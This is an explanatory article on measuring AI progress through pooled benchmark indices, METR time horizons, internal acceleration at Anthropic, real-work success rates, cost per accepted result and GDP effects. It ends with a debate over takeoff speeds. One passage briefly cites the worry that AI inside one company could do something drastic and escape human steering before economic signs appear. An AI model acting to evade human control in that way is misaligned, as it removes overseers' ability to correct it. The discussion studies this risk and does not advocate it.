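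A pooled index lasts longer because old benchmarks can leave it as new ones come in. Fable 5.2 scored 173.4 on Epoch's index. Epoch's trend, which uses data up to September, gives 168.0 for 12 November:

Lead: (173.4 − 168.0) ÷ 14 points per year ≈ 0.39 years, or between four and five months

Epoch's 90 percent range for a new record on that date was 164.5 to 174.1, so Fable 5.2 was near the top of the range but did not clearly break the trend. Scores on the index also change slightly when Epoch updates it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro has 154.0 points in an earlier Epoch dataset and 153.1 in the later one, a difference equal to about three weeks of progress.

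A release can be a record jump on one benchmark and ordinary on the index. In June 2026 the company Mercor tested Claude Fable 5 on APEX-SWE, its benchmark for software engineering. The model scored 65.5 percent, against 45.3 percent for Anthropic's previous best, and Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) calls this the largest jump it has recorded between consecutive leading releases. On Epoch's index, Fable 5 beat a 47-day-old record by less than a point:

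0.77 points ÷ 14 points per year − 47 days ≈ −27 days

By that calculation, Fable 5 was almost a month behind schedule. Software developers had good reason to be excited about it, but it was weak evidence that AI progress in general had sped up.

The clearest break in the index came in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. On the day they appeared, Epoch's trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for older models at about 132.6. The older line was rising by 6.4 points a year:

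Jump in level: (137.3 − 132.6) ÷ 6.4 ≈ 0.73 years, or almost nine months

The change in pace mattered more. Two years later, the gap between the two lines had grown to about 20 points, which equals more than three years of progress at the old rate.

A pooled index may not cover everything people care about. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest break could be hard to see. The three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress elsewhere may have been slower.

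### The length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a measure closer to what people want from an assistant. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that METR expects the model to complete with a given reliability, usually 50 percent. Task length is how long a human expert would need, not how long the AI takes.

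The horizon has grown exponentially. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt thought progress had sped up somewhat but saw no very large jumps.

This fits the pooled index well. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 percent reliability. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling about every 130 days. From early March to November 2026, the record on the index rose by about 15 points. The rule implies that the horizon doubled three times, so models came to handle tasks about eight times as long. Over the same months, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from under 1 percent to 79 percent.

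The horizon is much less reliable for judging a single release. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, twice the figure for GPT-5.2 eight weeks earlier. But Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Using the 135-day doubling time, and treating the six hours for GPT-5.2 as exact, the jump was:

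Central estimate: 1 doubling × 135 days − 56 days = 79 days ahead

Low end: log₂(5 ÷ 6) × 135 days − 56 days ≈ 92 days behind

High end: log₂(66 ÷ 6) × 135 days − 56 days ≈ 411 days ahead

Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real. In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, the point above which METR calls its estimates unreliable. Some observers declared that the model had broken the chart, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagreed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he noted that 50 percent is a low standard of reliability and that Mythos was not far off the trend on Epoch's broader index.

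Some weaknesses of the time horizon matter less for measuring jumps than for measuring levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor doesn't change the ratio between any two of them.

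Errors that affect only the newest models don't cancel out when those models are compared with earlier ones. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had inflated recent time horizons more than earlier ones. The correction lowered some horizons by 20 percent, which reduces a model's apparent lead by about six weeks. Long tasks are a particular problem because METR had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

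The definition of the horizon can matter even more than the data. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so one could define the horizon as the task length at which a model does as well as a person. If the model's success rate falls no faster than the person's, the two curves may never cross, and the horizon grows towards infinity. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* takes its title from such a value, which is more than 800,000 years.

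METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) covers abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

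### Counting models that nobody can buy

A record series of public models leaves out the systems that companies keep for themselves. METR spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, with access to results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's main finding that Anthropic's score on its own version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

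The verdict depends on which models are included. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Including unreleased models makes the change look like a lasting acceleration. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would move another 0.9 years ahead of its old trend every year.

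METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautions that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

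Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

### Performance on real work

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's original tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people or agents and seldom penalize mistakes. Tests on work that people needed done are therefore a better measure of how useful AI is in practice, although they are harder to compare over time.

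OpenAI's *Research acceleration* tracks how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 percent in March 2026 to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success rates varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

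Naam calculates that models reach 80 percent reliability only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap comes from the human times. METR's testers lack the background knowledge of someone already doing the job, who by some estimates could work up to ten times as fast. If that accounts for a full factor of ten, a gap of about three remains at OpenAI. At the benchmark pace, even the full gap of 33 would amount to less than two years of progress:

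log₂(33) × 135 days ≈ 680 days

But Naam also finds that between June and October the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend, so catching up could take longer. Five months is too short to tell how much longer.

Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Yet Fable 5.2 earned an average of 82 percent against that standard and Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. An employer who needs finished work would use all-or-nothing scoring and record a complete failure, while one who is happy to correct a good draft would see a large difference between Fable 5.2 and Astra.

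### The price of a fixed level of ability

List price is a poor measure of value for AI models because they differ in how much text they produce for each task. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports that OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much for GPT-6 Astra as for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models, found that Astra matched the more expensive Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index at about 40 percent of the cost per task. On coding tasks, Astra matched Fable 5.1 at $7.09 per task, about 40 percent less than Fable 5.1 cost.

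Revising a test can also change whether a model looks like good value. In the first comparison, Astra and Sol scored similarly on the general index, so Astra looked like poor value beside its predecessor. Artificial Analysis then corrected answer keys and improved its grading, and Astra led by four points on the revised index.

These are snapshots rather than a long series of prices for a fixed level of ability, so they don't show how far Astra was ahead of trend. They do limit how far ahead it could have been. A fall to 40 percent of the previous cost would equal ten years of progress only if costs had been falling by less than about 9 percent a year, and they have almost certainly been falling much faster. Claude Opus 5 appeared 45 days after Fable 5, and *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes it as cheaper to run and better at many tasks.

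Cost per attempt also leaves out failures and the time people spend checking. If someone checks every attempt and starts again after each failure:

Cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $7 and checking it costs $30, OpenAI's success rates by type of work imply that an accepted result would cost about $47 for monitoring a training run and $148 for writing the harder code. On the same assumptions, the rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours would have halved the cost of an accepted result, from $161 to $80, with no change in the developer's prices. Better reliability therefore makes AI cheaper to use in a way that a price list doesn't show.

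### Impact on software and national output

Evidence on software shows that a large gain in performance can lead to a much smaller gain in impact. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported these findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

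Bottlenecks could account for much of the difference. Suppose that writing code becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else needed for a release, such as deciding what to build and testing it, takes as long as before. If coding was originally 36 percent of the work:

1 ÷ (0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8) ≈ 1.3

Releases would rise by 30 percent, as observed. Even if coding took no time at all, they would rise by only about 56 percent over the original level. This simple model may be wrong about the cause, since some of the extra code may have had little value. But it shows why a large discontinuity in coding speed need not produce one in finished software.

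National economic figures are an even less direct measure of the technology, and they are easy to misread. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centers had raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3 percent. If the economy normally grows by 2 percent a year, that is about eight weeks of growth.

Furman's 0.3 percent figure measures investment, not early productivity gains. GDP counts a data center as output when companies build it, whether or not its computers turn out to be useful. GDP also excludes imports, so a $100 million data center that includes $70 million of imported chips and equipment adds only $30 million. Higher productivity would mean that people produce more per hour of work, and Furman called the signs of that "debatable and not large". Those gains may come later, as they did with electric motors in factories.

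### The dispute over GDP

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow transition to powerful AI as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, whereas at 3 percent a year output takes more than 23 years to double.

Christiano looks at economic output because he expects a slightly weaker AI to come before an extremely powerful one, and to be useful enough to transform the economy already. Total output also covers every use of AI and doesn't depend on anyone's choice of test. If Christiano is right, people will see the economy speed up before the most dangerous systems exist.

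Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that the date that matters is when people lose the ability to steer the outcome, which could come before GDP growth accelerates. For instance, a company might use its best systems mainly for its own research. Yudkowsky goes further and expects GDP to stay on trend until the world ends abruptly. He argues that a better tool often can't speed up the whole process. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

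Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect institutions to slow AI down, but they find this reassuring. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and expect its main effects to take decades, because developers have to turn new methods into products and organisations then have to change how they work. Benchmarks mostly measure the methods. Passing a bar exam does not show that a model can do a lawyer's job, so evidence of adoption and economic effects is a better guide to how much AI is changing the world.

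The two sides agree that GDP will probably respond late. They disagree about whether AI must spread widely before it can do something drastic. If it must, a slow response in GDP means that people have time to adapt. If a few systems inside one company are enough, AI could do something drastic before GDP responds.

The findings of 2026 partly support both sides. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had nearly doubled. This is the kind of change Kokotajlo worried about, since it happened inside one company and GDP could not have revealed it. But OpenAI's agents were still failing at more than half of tasks lasting two to four hours, and the large gain in coding had led to a much smaller gain in software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. GDP remains a good measure of how far AI has changed the economy, but a government that waited for it to accelerate before preparing for dangerous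 systems would be relying on Kokotajlo being wrong.

### Which measure suits which decision

A company deciding whether to use AI for a task needs to know how much each accepted result costs on its own work, including staff time spent checking. It can ignore most of the other measures. A government planning for unemployment needs figures on jobs, wages and hours in particular occupations, which benchmarks don't measure.

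The choice is harder for governments and developers that want to control the pace of AI development. OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, as Zvi notes in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures prediction error, and a model with a perplexity of eight is as uncertain about what comes next as someone choosing between eight equally likely options. It is a feature measure that changes smoothly, so it is a sensible way to track the pace of progress, provided that every company measures it on the same text. It would give poor warning of new abilities, because some seem to appear suddenly once prediction error falls below a certain level. Anyone regulating the pace would also need to test directly for the abilities they fear.

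| Decision | Most useful measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Did a new model break the general trend? | Pooled index, with its range of error | Favours tasks that a computer can check |
| Does the next model need stronger safeguards? | Tests of specific dangerous abilities, including on unreleased models | Results can change abruptly between models |
| Is AI development moving too fast? | Perplexity on shared text, and the pace of research inside companies | Companies control the data |
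| Should a company give this job to AI? | Cost per accepted result on its own work | Says little about other jobs |
| Which workers will need help? | Jobs, wages and hours by occupation | Responds late, and other causes affect it |
| How much richer has AI made a country? | Productivity, separately from investment | Responds later still |
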